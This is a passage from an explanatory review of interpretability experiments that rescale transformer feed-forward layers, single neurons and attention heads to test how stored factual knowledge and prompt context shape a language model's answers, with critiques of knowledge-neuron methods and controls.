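# Rescaling Transformer Components to Test How Stored Knowledge Shapes Generated Text

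## How a component's contribution is rescaled, and what that is meant to test

Rescaling is a method in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. A researcher multiplies the output of one part of a trained language model by a fixed number while the model runs, and records how the generated text or the probability of some fixed text changes. Multiplying by zero removes the part's contribution. Experiments have also used one half, two and ten.

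Much of this work is about facts. A model can name the capital of Poland with no document in its prompt, so the answer must come from its trained weights, and researchers want to know which parts supply it. Facts that a model can produce this way are its parametric knowledge, and facts in the prompt are contextual knowledge. Both are present in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system adds documents to the prompt for the model to answer from.

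### From a prompt to the next word

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer takes in a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

Each token position has a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. It starts as the token's stored embedding and passes through a stack of layers, 28 of them in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open model family that interpretability researchers often use. Each layer updates the vector in two steps, first attention and then a feed-forward network (FFN, also called an MLP). Each step computes a new vector and adds it to the old one, so at any point the vector equals the embedding plus everything added so far. This running sum is called the residual stream.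 Later papers credit this view of the transformer to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, write out the whole chain for Qwen2.5. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, the two steps are:

x_mid = h + Attention(Norm(h))

x_out = x_mid + FFN(Norm(x_mid))

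and x_out becomes the h of the next layer. Norm stands for normalisation. In Qwen and Llama models it divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by a constant learned in training. Every attention or feed-forward step therefore receives an input of roughly standard size, however long the stream has become. The stream itself stays unnormalised, and it grows. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured rapid growth with depth in Llama 3.1 70B, while the vectors that the layers add to it grew more slowly.

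After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one column per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Because the stream is a sum of component vectors, each logit is a sum of the components' contributions, all divided by the same factor in the final normalisation. A component whose vector lines up with the column for "Warsaw" raises the score of "Warsaw". Researchers can also apply the final normalisation and output matrix to the stream at a middle layer to get a provisional distribution over the next token, a method called the logit lens.

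Attention works through several heads per layer, again 28 in the Qwen model above. Each head assigns weights that add up to one to the current and earlier positions, uses them to average the linearly transformed vectors at those positions, and adds the result to the stream. Information moves between positions only through heads. An FFN works on one position at a time, using only the stream at that position and its own weights. This suggests that heads bring in what the prompt contains and FFNs bring in what training stored in the weights, but it doesn't establish it, because heads have trained weights too and an FFN can rework information that heads brought in a layer earlier.

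### The feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values

An FFN consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron i has two vectors of its own, a key k_i and a value v_i. The layer takes the dot product of its input x with the key and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function f, which yields the neuron's activation, m_i = f(x·k_i). The layer's output is the sum of the value vectors, each weighted by its activation:

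FFN(x) = m_1·v_1 + m_2·v_2 + … + m_n·v_n

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that this formula describes a memory in which the keys detect patterns in the text and the values hold what tends to follow. FFNs contain about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, so they could store a lot. The team examined a 16-layer model of Wikipedia text with 4,096 neurons per layer. For 160 randomly chosen keys, they collected the 25 passages that activated each key most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the bottom layer responded to passages ending in the word "substitutes", and one in the top layer responded to passages about television programmes. To test the values, the team multiplied each value vector by the output matrix and checked whether the top-ranked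 token matched the one that followed the passage that most activated the corresponding key. In the lower ten layers it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, against 0.0004 per cent by chance.

The evidence is weaker than the word "memory" implies. A match rate of 3.5 per cent is far above chance but leaves most neurons unexplained, and some of the clearest matches look more like habits of phrasing ("bees and wasps resemble" is followed by "each") than facts about the world. Single neurons did not determine the output either. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's combined top token differed from that of every individual neuron.

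Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) provided evidence closer to factual recall in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They applied the logit lens to GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. "Poland" ranked first in the provisional distribution from layer 15 to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, a change caused by the vector that layer 19's FFN added. They then replaced the upper FFNs' outputs with this vector while the model processed strings of random words that included another country's name. Although the strings did not mention capitals, the right capital became the top token in 21.3 per cent of cases, and its average rank improved from about tenth to third. Removing FFNs reduced performance relatively little on tasks where the prompt already contained the answer.

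That contrast explains much of the interest in intervening on FFNs. *FACTUM* (2026), a method for detecting false citations in RAG, still assumes that the FFN is the recall pathway, and takes the length of the vector the FFN adds as the "parametric force" behind a citation. This length is easy to measure, but a long vector might carry grammar or formatting as easily as a fact, and length alone doesn't show which.

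### The scale factor

To rescale an FFN, a researcher leaves its input alone and multiplies its output before it joins the stream:

x_out = x_mid + α·FFN(x_mid)

where FFN now includes the normalisation in front of it. The number α is the scale factor, and α = 1 leaves the model unchanged.

Some researchers multiply the activations instead, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) do in *ParamMute*, a method for making RAG answers follow their documents. This has the same effect, because multiplying every m_i by α multiplies the whole sum by α. The exception is when the FFN also adds a constant bias vector, as in the version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), because scaling the activations leaves that vector unchanged. Multiplying the vector that goes into the FFN's normalisation would have no effect, because the normalisation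 would divide the factor out.

The same formula works for smaller and larger components. For one attention head, α multiplies that head's vector and the other heads keep a factor of 1. For one neuron, α multiplies the single term m_i·v_i. Researchers use this to test "knowledge neurons", each of which they have linked to a particular fact. *TAPIOCA* (2026), a study of why deleting layers can improve a model on unfamiliar inputs, scales everything that a layer adds. Setting α = 0 is equivalent to deleting the layer, while any α above zero, such as 0.2, keeps every connection and changes only the magnitude. Accuracy rose almost steadily as α fell, which suggests that the gain came from shrinking what the layer adds rather than from removing connections.

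What α does over its range:

- At α = 0 the component adds nothing. This is one form of ablation; other forms substitute an average or borrowed value for the zero.
- Between 0 and 1 it adds the same vector, only shorter.
- Above 1 it adds a longer vector than the model computed.
- Below 0 it adds the vector in reverse, which directly lowers the scores of tokens it used to raise.

Removing a component tests whether an answer depends on it, while amplifying it tests whether adding more of the same vector moves the answer further in some direction. Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, did both to every FFN in several models, one layer at a time, varying the scaling factor α from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25.

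Rescaling always acts on a vector that the model itself produced, whereas steering adds a vector that a researcher built elsewhere to the residual stream. Steering papers often call their coefficient α too, but in steering, α = 0 leaves the model unchanged. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), for example, adding a vector that separates grid-shaped from ring-shaped graphs moved predictions on ring prompts toward the grid, and a negative coefficient moved them the other way.

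### Information present and information used

An older way to study the residual stream is probing, which means recording the stream on many inputs and training a small classifier to predict some property from the recordings. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, did this with Llama 3 8B. Half of their prompts contained a passage that contradicted the model's own answer, and half a passage that agreed with it. A logistic regression distinguished the two kinds of prompt with about 90 per cent accuracy. Accuracy was at chance in the early layers, rose from about the eighth and peaked at the fourteenth.

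So the stream differs between the two cases, but the probe cannot show whether the model uses the difference. The classifier could even have picked up some other oddity of the contradicting passages. Rescaling is a way to test whether the model uses the difference, because the researcher changes the model's computation and observes what follows.

In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B questions such as which continent Kenya is in. After taking out the part that tracks the continents themselves, they found a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes a question about Kenya from one about China. They then multiplied the stream's coordinate along that direction, measured from the midpoint between the two questions, by 0 or −1. In early layers the distinction was already readable, but changing it had no detectable effect on the answer. The effect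 appeared only in later layers.

### What normalisation does to a large scale factor

Intervening on one component still changes more than that component, because of the normalisation. If the stream at some position has length 10 before the FFN, and the FFN adds a vector of length 2 at right angles to it, the total length is √(100 + 4), or about 10.2. The next normalisation divides everything by a number proportional to that total. The table gives the size of each part after dividing by the total length. The learned constants in a real model would affect each part equally at every α, so they don't change the comparison.

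| α | FFN vector | Total length | FFN after normalisation | Everything else after normalisation | Turn in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2, reversed | 10.2 | −0.20 | 0.98 | 22.6° |
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 11.3° |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10.05 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 5.6° |
| 1 | 2 | 10.2 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0° |
| 2 | 4 | 10.8 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 10.5° |
| 10 | 20 | 22.4 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 52.1° |

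At α = 10, the FFN's part grows from 0.20 to 0.89, a factor of 4.6 rather than ten. Everything else, including the embedding, every earlier FFN and every head that brought something in from the prompt, shrinks by a factor of 2.2. Amplifying one component tenfold therefore also reduces all the others to less than half. Removal has no comparable side effect, since the rest only goes from 0.98 to 1.00. In this geometry, doubling is close to a mirror image of removal, while multiplying by ten is far from it. Doubling turns the stream by 10.5 degrees, and removal turns it by 11.3 degrees in the opposite direction.

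Later layers do little to undo the imbalance by themselves. Their input is normalised, so a larger stream does not in itself make them add longer vectors, and a vector of ordinary length has less effect on a stream vector of length 22 than on one of length 10.

The effect can be larger in real models than in the example. In Yang's measurements on models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, the FFN's vector had a median length of 0.33 to 0.40 relative to the stream, depending on the group of layers. A tenfold amplification then makes the vector about 3.6 times as long as the stream, instead of twice as long, and shrinks everything else by a factor of 3.5. The ratio also varies with depth. Csordás and colleagues found that it drops sharply around the middle of Llama 3.1 70B and rises again in the last few layers, so the same α makes a large change in some layers and a modest one in others. The example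 also simplifies by placing the added vectors at right angles to the stream. In much of the first half of Llama 3.1 70B they point partly against the stream, and in the second half partly along it.

The side effect can be mistaken for a finding. These experiments often measure the outcome by negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token of a fixed text, averaged over the text. Less probable text has a higher NLL. Suppose the rest of the stream puts "Warsaw" 4 logits ahead of "Kraków", and the last FFN favours neither. If these are the only two candidates, "Warsaw" has a probability of 98 per cent and an NLL of 0.02. Multiplying the FFN's output by ten, with the lengths in the table, shrinks the lead from 4 to 1.8. The probability drops to 86 per cent and the NLL rises to 0.15, although the amplified vector contains nothing about Polish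 cities. This shrinkage cannot put "Kraków" in front, so a change in which answer leads is better evidence than a rise in NLL, at least when the component sits near the top of the network, with little computation after it.

In experiments, too, removing a component and doubling its contribution often don't have opposite effects. Yang scored each change of α by the right answer's logit minus that of its best rival. If the score changed linearly with α, doubling would lower it wherever removal raised it. But when Qwen2.5-7B had to retrieve a sentence that shared its wording with the question, both removal and doubling lowered the score for 18 of the 28 FFNs. On questions about natural documents, both changes raised the score for 9 of the 32 FFNs in Qwen3.5-9B. Anyone who had tested only one of the two values in these cases would probably have predicted the effect of the other incorrectly.

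### From a changed answer to a claim about stored facts

If a component brings stored facts into the answer, raising its α should move answers toward what the model would output from memory, and lowering it should move them away. This shift is visible only when memory and the prompt disagree, which researchers call a knowledge conflict. For example, the model's weights might favour Warsaw while the passage in the prompt names Kraków. A more realistic case is a passage that reports an election held after training ended.

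Setting up a conflict requires knowing what the model's memory holds. Huang and colleagues asked the model each question many times without a document and discarded the question if the most frequent answer came up in fewer than half of the attempts. They also counted answers that match the document separately from answers that match memory, because a damaged model may do neither and name a third city, or no city.

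Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, multiplied the outputs of certain late FFNs by ten and measured the NLL of truthful answers. Huang and colleagues scaled FFNs down and measured the NLL of answers that contradicted the document. Both teams expected the NLL to rise, and it did. However, it would also rise if the intervention had made the model worse at predicting text in general. Almost any result of this kind could be explained by such general damage, so an experiment needs controls to rule it out.

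One control is to rescale comparable components by the same factor. Sun and colleagues paired each FFN under test with the nearest one in an adjacent layer, and each head with another head in the same layer. This controls for position, but the paired components may still add vectors of different lengths, and by the arithmetic above a longer vector does more collateral harm at α = 10. Yang therefore also matched components on relative length. Halving the output of three FFNs identified as harmful on a calibration set raised the right answer's lead by 3.01 logits on average on new questions. Halving randomly chosen FFNs raised it by 0.13, and halving FFNs of similar relative length lowered it by 0.14.

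A related control replaces the component's change with a random vector of equal length. Wei and colleagues drew eight such vectors for every intervention, and in *Belief or Circuitry?* they had almost no effect. The test is lenient because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is nearly at right angles to any direction that later layers respond to, whereas another real component's output is not random. Passing the test therefore rules out little more than the size of the change as the explanation.

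The test should also use different kinds of text. If amplifying an FFN thought to carry facts raises the NLL of a passage that requires no stored fact as much as it raises the NLL of the answer in a conflict, the result doesn't support a link between that FFN and facts. α should take several values, both below and above 1. An effect that grows steadily as α rises from 1 to 1.25 and 1.5 likely reflects what the component normally does, but one that appears only at α = 10 may reflect how the network responds when a single vector makes up nine-tenths of its input.

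That last possibility is the off-distribution worry. Training shaped each layer to handle the streams that ordinary text produces, and a rescaled component can create a stream unlike any of them. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who alter internal states often assume the altered states are realistic without testing this, and that some have multiplied internal features by as much as 15. Some departures from realistic states are harmless, but others trigger computation that the model does not normally use. Even a small scale factor does not guarantee a realistic state. Grant and colleagues prove that, for most shapes the set of natural states could have, even swapping single coordinates between two natural states will eventually produce a state outside the set. A scale factor of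 zero carries the same risk because an FFN's output is almost never exactly zero in normal operation. Later layers may also partly compensate for the missing vector.

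## Silencing and doubling neurons linked to single facts

The smallest components that researchers have rescaled in search of stored facts are single feed-forward neurons. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed that a handful of neurons express each fact, and tested the idea by setting those neurons to zero or doubling them. They used BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, rather than writing text word by word. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 feed-forward neurons, or 36,864 in all, which is small by current standards.

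The facts came from ParaRel, a dataset that phrases each fact in several ways. The team used 27,738 facts, including that Dublin is the capital of Ireland. These facts covered 34 relations, such as "capital" and "place of birth", with between eight and nine phrasings per relation on average.

### How integrated gradients selects a neuron

To find the neurons for a fact, the team used integrated gradients, a method that other researchers had designed to work out how much each part of a network's input contributes to its output. Dai and colleagues applied it to neurons. Let P(α) be the probability of "Dublin" when α multiplies one neuron's activation at the blank. The neuron's score adds up the slope of P as α goes from 0 to 1:

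score = ∫₀¹ P′(α) dα = P(1) − P(0)

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it shows that the score is how much probability the correct answer loses when the neuron is set to zero. If "Dublin" has a probability of 0.60 with the neuron intact and 0.45 without it, the score is 0.15. The score is negative if removing the neuron makes the correct answer more likely. The team approximated the integral with 20 evenly spaced values of α.

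For each prompt, the team kept neurons that scored more than a fifth of the highest score. For each fact, they then kept only the neurons that passed this test in most of its phrasings, reasoning that neurons tied to particular wording would drop out. The required share of phrasings started at 70 per cent, and the team adjusted it for each relation until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The final average of 4.13 therefore follows from the settings and doesn't show that BERT needs only four neurons for a fact. For Ireland's capital, the procedure left two neurons, both near the top of the network.

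### What silencing and doubling did

Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability BERT gave the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.60 would fall to about 0.43 or rise to about 0.79. Neither average shows how often BERT's top answer changed. In a baseline test on a similar number of neurons with the highest activations, silencing them lowered the probability by 1.47 per cent and doubling them lowered it by 1.27 per cent.

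The silencing result was almost guaranteed, because the team had chosen neurons that each lower the answer's probability when zeroed, and the paper describes no separate prompts for the test. The baseline was also easy to beat, because many of the most active neurons are active regardless of the prompt. On average, two facts from different relations shared 1.92 of their roughly four baseline neurons, compared with 0.09 knowledge neurons.

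Doubling is more informative than silencing because the score only covers α from 0 to 1, and P could have fallen beyond that. The gain from doubling was about as large as the loss from silencing, which suggests that P is close to linear from α = 0 to α = 2. Doubling is also a mild intervention, since it changes only about four of 36,864 neurons, so it is less likely to push the model off-distribution than scaling a whole layer by α = 10.

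Dai and colleagues also collected web sentences that mention both parts of a fact and hid the answer. The fact's neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on these sentences, against 0.019 on sentences that mention only the subject. The Dublin neurons responded most to sentences about "the capital and largest city of Ireland" and hardly at all to some tourist copy about Dublin. That pattern fits neurons linked to the fact, but it would also fit neurons that respond to the word "capital".

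The other test tried to erase a whole relation by zeroing the value vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts. The team measured the change in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average NLL. Erasing the neurons for places of birth raised perplexity by 106.6 per cent on that relation and by 1.1 per cent on others. The comparison with other relations controls for general damage better than the main experiment does, but the test identifies neurons linked to a relation, not to single facts. A neuron that promotes city names whenever the prompt asks for a birthplace would pass this test without storing anyone's birthplace.

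### Two facts in one question

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) extended the experiment to three larger models that write text, and to questions that combine two facts, such as "Who is the chairperson of the manufacturer of the Holden Caprice?" To answer, a model has to recall that General Motors makes the car and that Mary Barra chairs General Motors. The team kept 1,072 questions whose two facts all three models could recall separately, and found an average of between 22 and 28 neurons per fact. They multiplied the neurons' activations by a number above 1 when a model answered the combined question wrongly, and set them to zero when it answered correctly. The control was an equal number of randomly chosen neurons.

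The table shows the percentage of answers that changed from wrong to right under amplification and from right to wrong under silencing. The models answered without writing out their reasoning.

| Neurons rescaled | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplified: first fact | 18 | 20 | 21 |
| Amplified: second fact | 29 | 30 | 35 |
| Amplified: both facts | 31 | 35 | 38 |
| Amplified: random | 3 | 18 | 1 |
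| Silenced: first fact | 32 | 38 | 38 |
| Silenced: second fact | 47 | 51 | 53 |
| Silenced: both facts | 77 | 64 | 92 |
| Silenced: random | 9 | 26 | 4 |

Silencing or doubling these neurons changed the answers themselves, often in most cases, and the same interventions on random neurons had much less effect in two of the three models. The team's conclusion that failed recall causes more than a third of the reasoning errors seems premature, because they chose the second fact's neurons for raising the probability of "Mary Barra", which is also the answer to the combined question. Doubling those neurons could make that answer more likely directly, without a recall step in between.

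The first fact's neurons provide a cleaner test because they were found with "General Motors" as the answer. Amplifying them corrected 18 per cent of the errors in Mistral and 21 per cent in Llama 3, well above the random control, even though the control had as many neurons as both facts combined. In Llama 2, amplifying them corrected 20 per cent and the control corrected 18 per cent, so most of the apparent benefit there could come from disturbing any set of neurons.

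The same paper includes a small check of whether these neurons only promote a word. It measures the average activation of the 26 neurons for the fact that Paris is the capital of France, using prompts that all lead to "Paris". In Llama 2, the average was about 2.0 on prompts about the capital and between 1.1 and 1.4 on prompts that mentioned the Louvre, the Seine or the City of Love. So the neurons respond to more than the next word, though they stay fairly active when the capital is irrelevant.

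The neurons linked to a fact also became more active when the prompt contradicted it. After a false statement that George Eliot died in Atlanta, the neurons for Eliot's real place of death were more active than after an unrelated sentence. The team suggests that models become more confident in a stored fact when a prompt contradicts it. But the false sentence also names Eliot and mentions a death, which might be enough to activate the neurons, so the right comparison would have been a true sentence about Eliot's death.

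### Facts with more than one set of neurons

If either of two sets of neurons can supply a fact, silencing only one set changes little, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that it has no role. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, looked for such cases in BERT, GPT-2 and two multilingual models. They call these neurons degenerate, a term from biology for different parts that can do the same job while each also has jobs of its own. In their illustration, a fact has ten knowledge neurons. Silencing neurons 1 and 2 has little effect, as does silencing 3, 4 and 5, but silencing all five sharply lowers the probability of the answer.

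Dai and colleagues' score would miss a fully redundant neuron, because the score equals the effect of zeroing that neuron alone. Chen and colleagues changed the starting point of the integral from zero to the activation the neuron has when a mask or end-of-text token replaces one word of the prompt. With this change, a neuron can score well but have little effect when silenced. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) points out that researchers have adapted integrated gradients to internal components in many ways, which do not necessarily keep the original method's guarantees. Two papers can use the term "knowledge neurons" for sets chosen in different ways.

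The evidence for redundancy is mixed. Testing every subset of n neurons takes 2ⁿ trials, so the 2023 search was limited to pairs. A follow-up, *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2024), allowed larger sets and grouped neurons by the strength of the weights connecting them. In GPT-2, silencing some of a fact's sets lowered the answer's probability by 9.32 per cent on average, and silencing all of them lowered it by 55.60 per cent. In the same comparison, completely silencing the pairs found by the 2023 method lowered it by only 0.9 per cent.

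The jump from 9 to 56 per cent is what we would expect from redundancy. However, the 2024 method favours this result because it only kept sets that could sustain the answer by themselves, and silencing every set also removes more neurons than silencing some. Redundancy is still a good reason not to conclude much from a null result from silencing, as is self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for a missing one.

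### The same procedure finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ran Dai and colleagues' procedure on BERT with grammar in place of facts. Each sentence had a blank for "this", "that", "these" or "those", which had to agree with the noun, as in "Carl cures those horses". The procedure identified the same neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those". It identified a second neuron for 93 per cent of the combinations with "this" and 75 per cent of the combinations with "that".

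Silencing the plural neuron made most singular words more likely and plural words less likely, including "two", "both" and "several", which the search had not used. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can come before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but is used more often with plurals. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together as well as the grammatical rule. The grammar neurons were in the same upper layers as the fact neurons, and the procedure narrowed both sets down to a similar degree.

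The procedure therefore finds neurons that influence whatever answer the researcher specifies, whether or not it is a fact. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) lists later uses of the same template for social bias, particular languages and culture. Other researchers have scaled neurons that predict hallucination. Rephrasing the prompt can't filter out every neuron that isn't specific to the fact, because some features of the answer stay the same. Every way of asking for Ireland's capital calls for the name of a city, so a neuron that promotes city names in general would survive as easily as one for Dublin.

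Niu and colleagues also objected that silencing the neurons rarely changed a decision. In the grammar task, at most 5.2 per cent of BERT's choices flipped, and in an earlier evaluation of the method on facts, edits succeeded in between 1.66 and 47.86 per cent of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Their other objection concerns ROME, a different method that edits FFN weights. After ROME had changed Canada's capital to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit made the model say that people with a toothache go to a lawyer, it still said that people with "tooth pain" go to a dentist. Niu and colleagues conclude that FFNs store "token expression patterns", which they don't consider knowledge.

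The point about method seems right, but the conclusion goes further than the evidence. A procedure that finds grammar neurons when applied to grammar may still find fact neurons when applied to facts. We would also expect few flipped decisions if a fact depends on many neurons, or on several redundant sets. And a model could store the step from Canada to Ottawa in one direction only, so that editing it would not change the answer to the reverse question. Whether to call that knowledge is partly a matter of definition, but it would still be information about Canada in the weights, which is what the rescaling experiments are meant to locate.

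### The same neurons for Paris, Berlin and Jupiter

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) more directly challenges the idea that single neurons store particular facts. It studies the last FFN of GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters. Balogh had already described 27 of that layer's 3,072 neurons as a routing system, in which some neurons push the prediction toward function words such as "the", "in" and "a", and others suppress unsuitable candidates. Balogh then applied integrated gradients to the layer for 20 factual prompts and took the top 20 neurons for each. On average, 7.3 of the 20 belonged to the routing system, and eight routing neurons each appeared for 16 to 19 of the 20 prompts. Neurons that store particular facts should instead differ between "Paris", "Berlin" and "Jupiter".

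Zeroing the top 20 neurons raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. The probability rose for 17 of the 20 prompts, by up to 24.3 points, barely changed for two and fell for one. According to Balogh, the answer is already in the residual stream before the last FFN, and the selected neurons dilute it with function words. They have large scores because they control the output, even though they don't store the answer.

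This result is odd because, by the formula above, removing a neuron with a high positive score lowers the answer's probability. Removing 20 such neurons together could raise it only if they interacted strongly. Balogh does not state whether the experiment ranked neurons by signed or absolute score. An absolute ranking would explain the result, because the list would include neurons that lower the answer's probability. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) notes that these scores can be large in either direction. An absolute ranking would also make the test different from that of Dai and colleagues, whose threshold keeps only neurons with positive scores.

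The two experiments differ in other ways too:

- Dai and colleagues searched all 12 layers and kept about four neurons per fact. Balogh took a fixed 20 from one layer, which brings in neurons with weaker links to the answer.
- Dai and colleagues required a neuron to pass in most phrasings of a fact, and Balogh's account describes no such step.
- BERT has to put one word in a blank. GPT-2 can continue "The capital of France is" with "the" or "a", and on one such prompt the unaltered model ranked "Paris" only fifth. Neurons that promote function words therefore compete with the answer in GPT-2 far more than they would in BERT.

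Balogh leaves open whether the BERT neurons store facts or also route, which a test with twenty prompts and one small model could not settle. The experiment is also weak evidence about where GPT-2 keeps its facts. Balogh argues that the facts reach the last FFN through attention, but removing attention heads lowered the answer's probability by only 1.4 points, and the stream at that depth also contains the output of 11 earlier FFNs. The FFN that supplied "Warsaw" in Merullo and colleagues' experiment was also several layers below the top. Balogh does show that a list of neurons chosen by integrated gradients can consist largely of general-purpose neurons, so anyone using the method should check how often the same neurons recur across facts.

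### Influence and storage

A component influences an answer if changing α changes the answer's probability. It stores a fact if its weights contain the information that links, for example, Ireland to Dublin. A component that stores a fact may have no influence when silenced alone, because other components store the same fact. A component can also strongly influence an answer without storing any fact. For example, a neuron that responds to "not" can determine whether a model outputs "Paris" without storing anything about France. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), restoring 256 neurons linked to negation raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05 and lowered that of the alternative by 2.47. This shifted the gap between the two by 24.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for matched random neurons.

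Successfully editing a fact at some location is also weaker evidence that the fact is stored there than it seems. Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's embedding from the value vectors of a fact's neurons and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer ranked first in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found that a contrast like this can disappear with a better edit. Adding a standard steering vector at 16 of 1,024 attention heads, which a probe had linked to truthfulness, made answers more truthful, while adding one at random heads mostly didn't. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edit for each location, random heads often worked just as well. Rescaling is less prone to this problem because it has only one number to adjust, but its success can still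 depend on the intervention as much as on the location.

Newer experiments use stricter tests. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests whether groups of 2 to 128 neurons are necessary, meaning that the output changes a lot without the group, and sufficient, meaning that the group can keep the output close to the original. The control shuffles neurons between groups within each layer. Every run also uses the same "always on" neurons, so the kind of neuron that kept recurring in Balogh's lists cannot make a real group look better than a shuffled one.

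In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) report the most specific single-neuron result so far. They looked for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place, whatever the prompt asks about it. In an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, they found one for Barack Obama and lowered its α from 1 to −3. On a scale that compares the intact model with its answers about unfamiliar names, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of 200 such neurons, 131 passed a similar test.

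They also tested the reverse by replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the average vector for an entity, and moving one neuron toward the value it has for the real name. The right answer appeared among the top five tokens for 63.3 per cent of the questions the model could normally answer, compared with 1.8 per cent when they used another entity's neuron. The 63.3 per cent is somewhat optimistic because the team picked the best strength for each entity from values as high as 200. Values that high, like α = −3, are well outside the neuron's range on ordinary text. The effects were weaker and less consistent in model families other than Qwen.

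A single early neuron is unlikely to store facts as different as Obama's spouse, birthplace and party. Yona and colleagues call such neurons "access points", which identify the person so that later layers can supply the facts. Their influence is far more selective than that of Balogh's function-word neurons, though how selective is uncertain for some names. The team's procedure picked the same neuron for Paris when they wrote the name in other languages, so that neuron does more than match a string of letters. But the procedure also picked one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and one for both Troy and Helen of Troy.

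## Rescaling attention heads when memory and prompt disagree

Only attention heads can carry a false statement from the prompt to the position where the model answers, so they are a natural place to look when memory and the prompt disagree. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) found one head in a small model whose scale factor largely determined whether the model followed its memory or the prompt. Later experiments confirmed that heads can influence which one a model follows, but made it less clear what such a head does.

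### A memory head and an in-context head

The team told the model, for example, that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked it for the capital of Poland. "Warsaw" is the answer from memory and "London" the answer from the prompt. The team made 62,992 such prompts by combining 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. They had the model write a sentence and checked which city it named. Neither answer is a mistake, since the prompt doesn't specify whether to accept the false statement. Pythia 1.4B, an open model with 24 layers of 16 heads, gave the memorised city in 43 per cent of cases and the prompt's city in 26 per cent. In most of the rest it only repeated the country's name.

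To rank the heads, the team took the vector that each head adds to the residual stream, multiplied it by the output-matrix columns for "Warsaw" and "London", and subtracted one result from the other. The difference is the head's direct effect on the choice, excluding any effect it has through later layers. The team computed it for 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory and half from the prompt. The heads' roles varied from batch to batch, but a few heads consistently pushed toward one side. The team then tried a range of scale factors on these heads with the same 200 prompts and kept the one with the strongest effect in each direction, a "memory head" in layer 15 and an "in-context head" in layer 19.

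Scaling the memory head by α = −0.7 switched 86 per cent of the memorised answers among the tuning prompts to the prompt's answer. On the full set, the prompt's answers rose from 26 to 86.2 per cent and memorised answers fell from 43 to 4 per cent. Increasing the share of memorised answers was much harder. Amplifying the memory head raised it only from 43 to 50 per cent, and giving the in-context head a negative factor had a similarly small effect. Amplifying the in-context head added 12 percentage points to the prompt's answers but took about 20 from the memorised ones, so the model replaced some correct cities with answers that matched neither the prompt nor the memorised fact.

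### What the negative factor does

A factor of −0.7 reverses the head's contribution as well as shrinking it. Suppose "Warsaw" leads "London" by 3 logits and the memory head supplies 2 of them. Removing the head leaves a lead of 1, so the model still answers "Warsaw". At α = −0.7 the head pushes toward "London" by 1.4 logits, and "London" wins by 0.4. The total change is 1.7 times the head's normal contribution. The 86 per cent therefore shows that the reverse of the head's vector is an effective push toward the prompt's answer, but it doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on this head.

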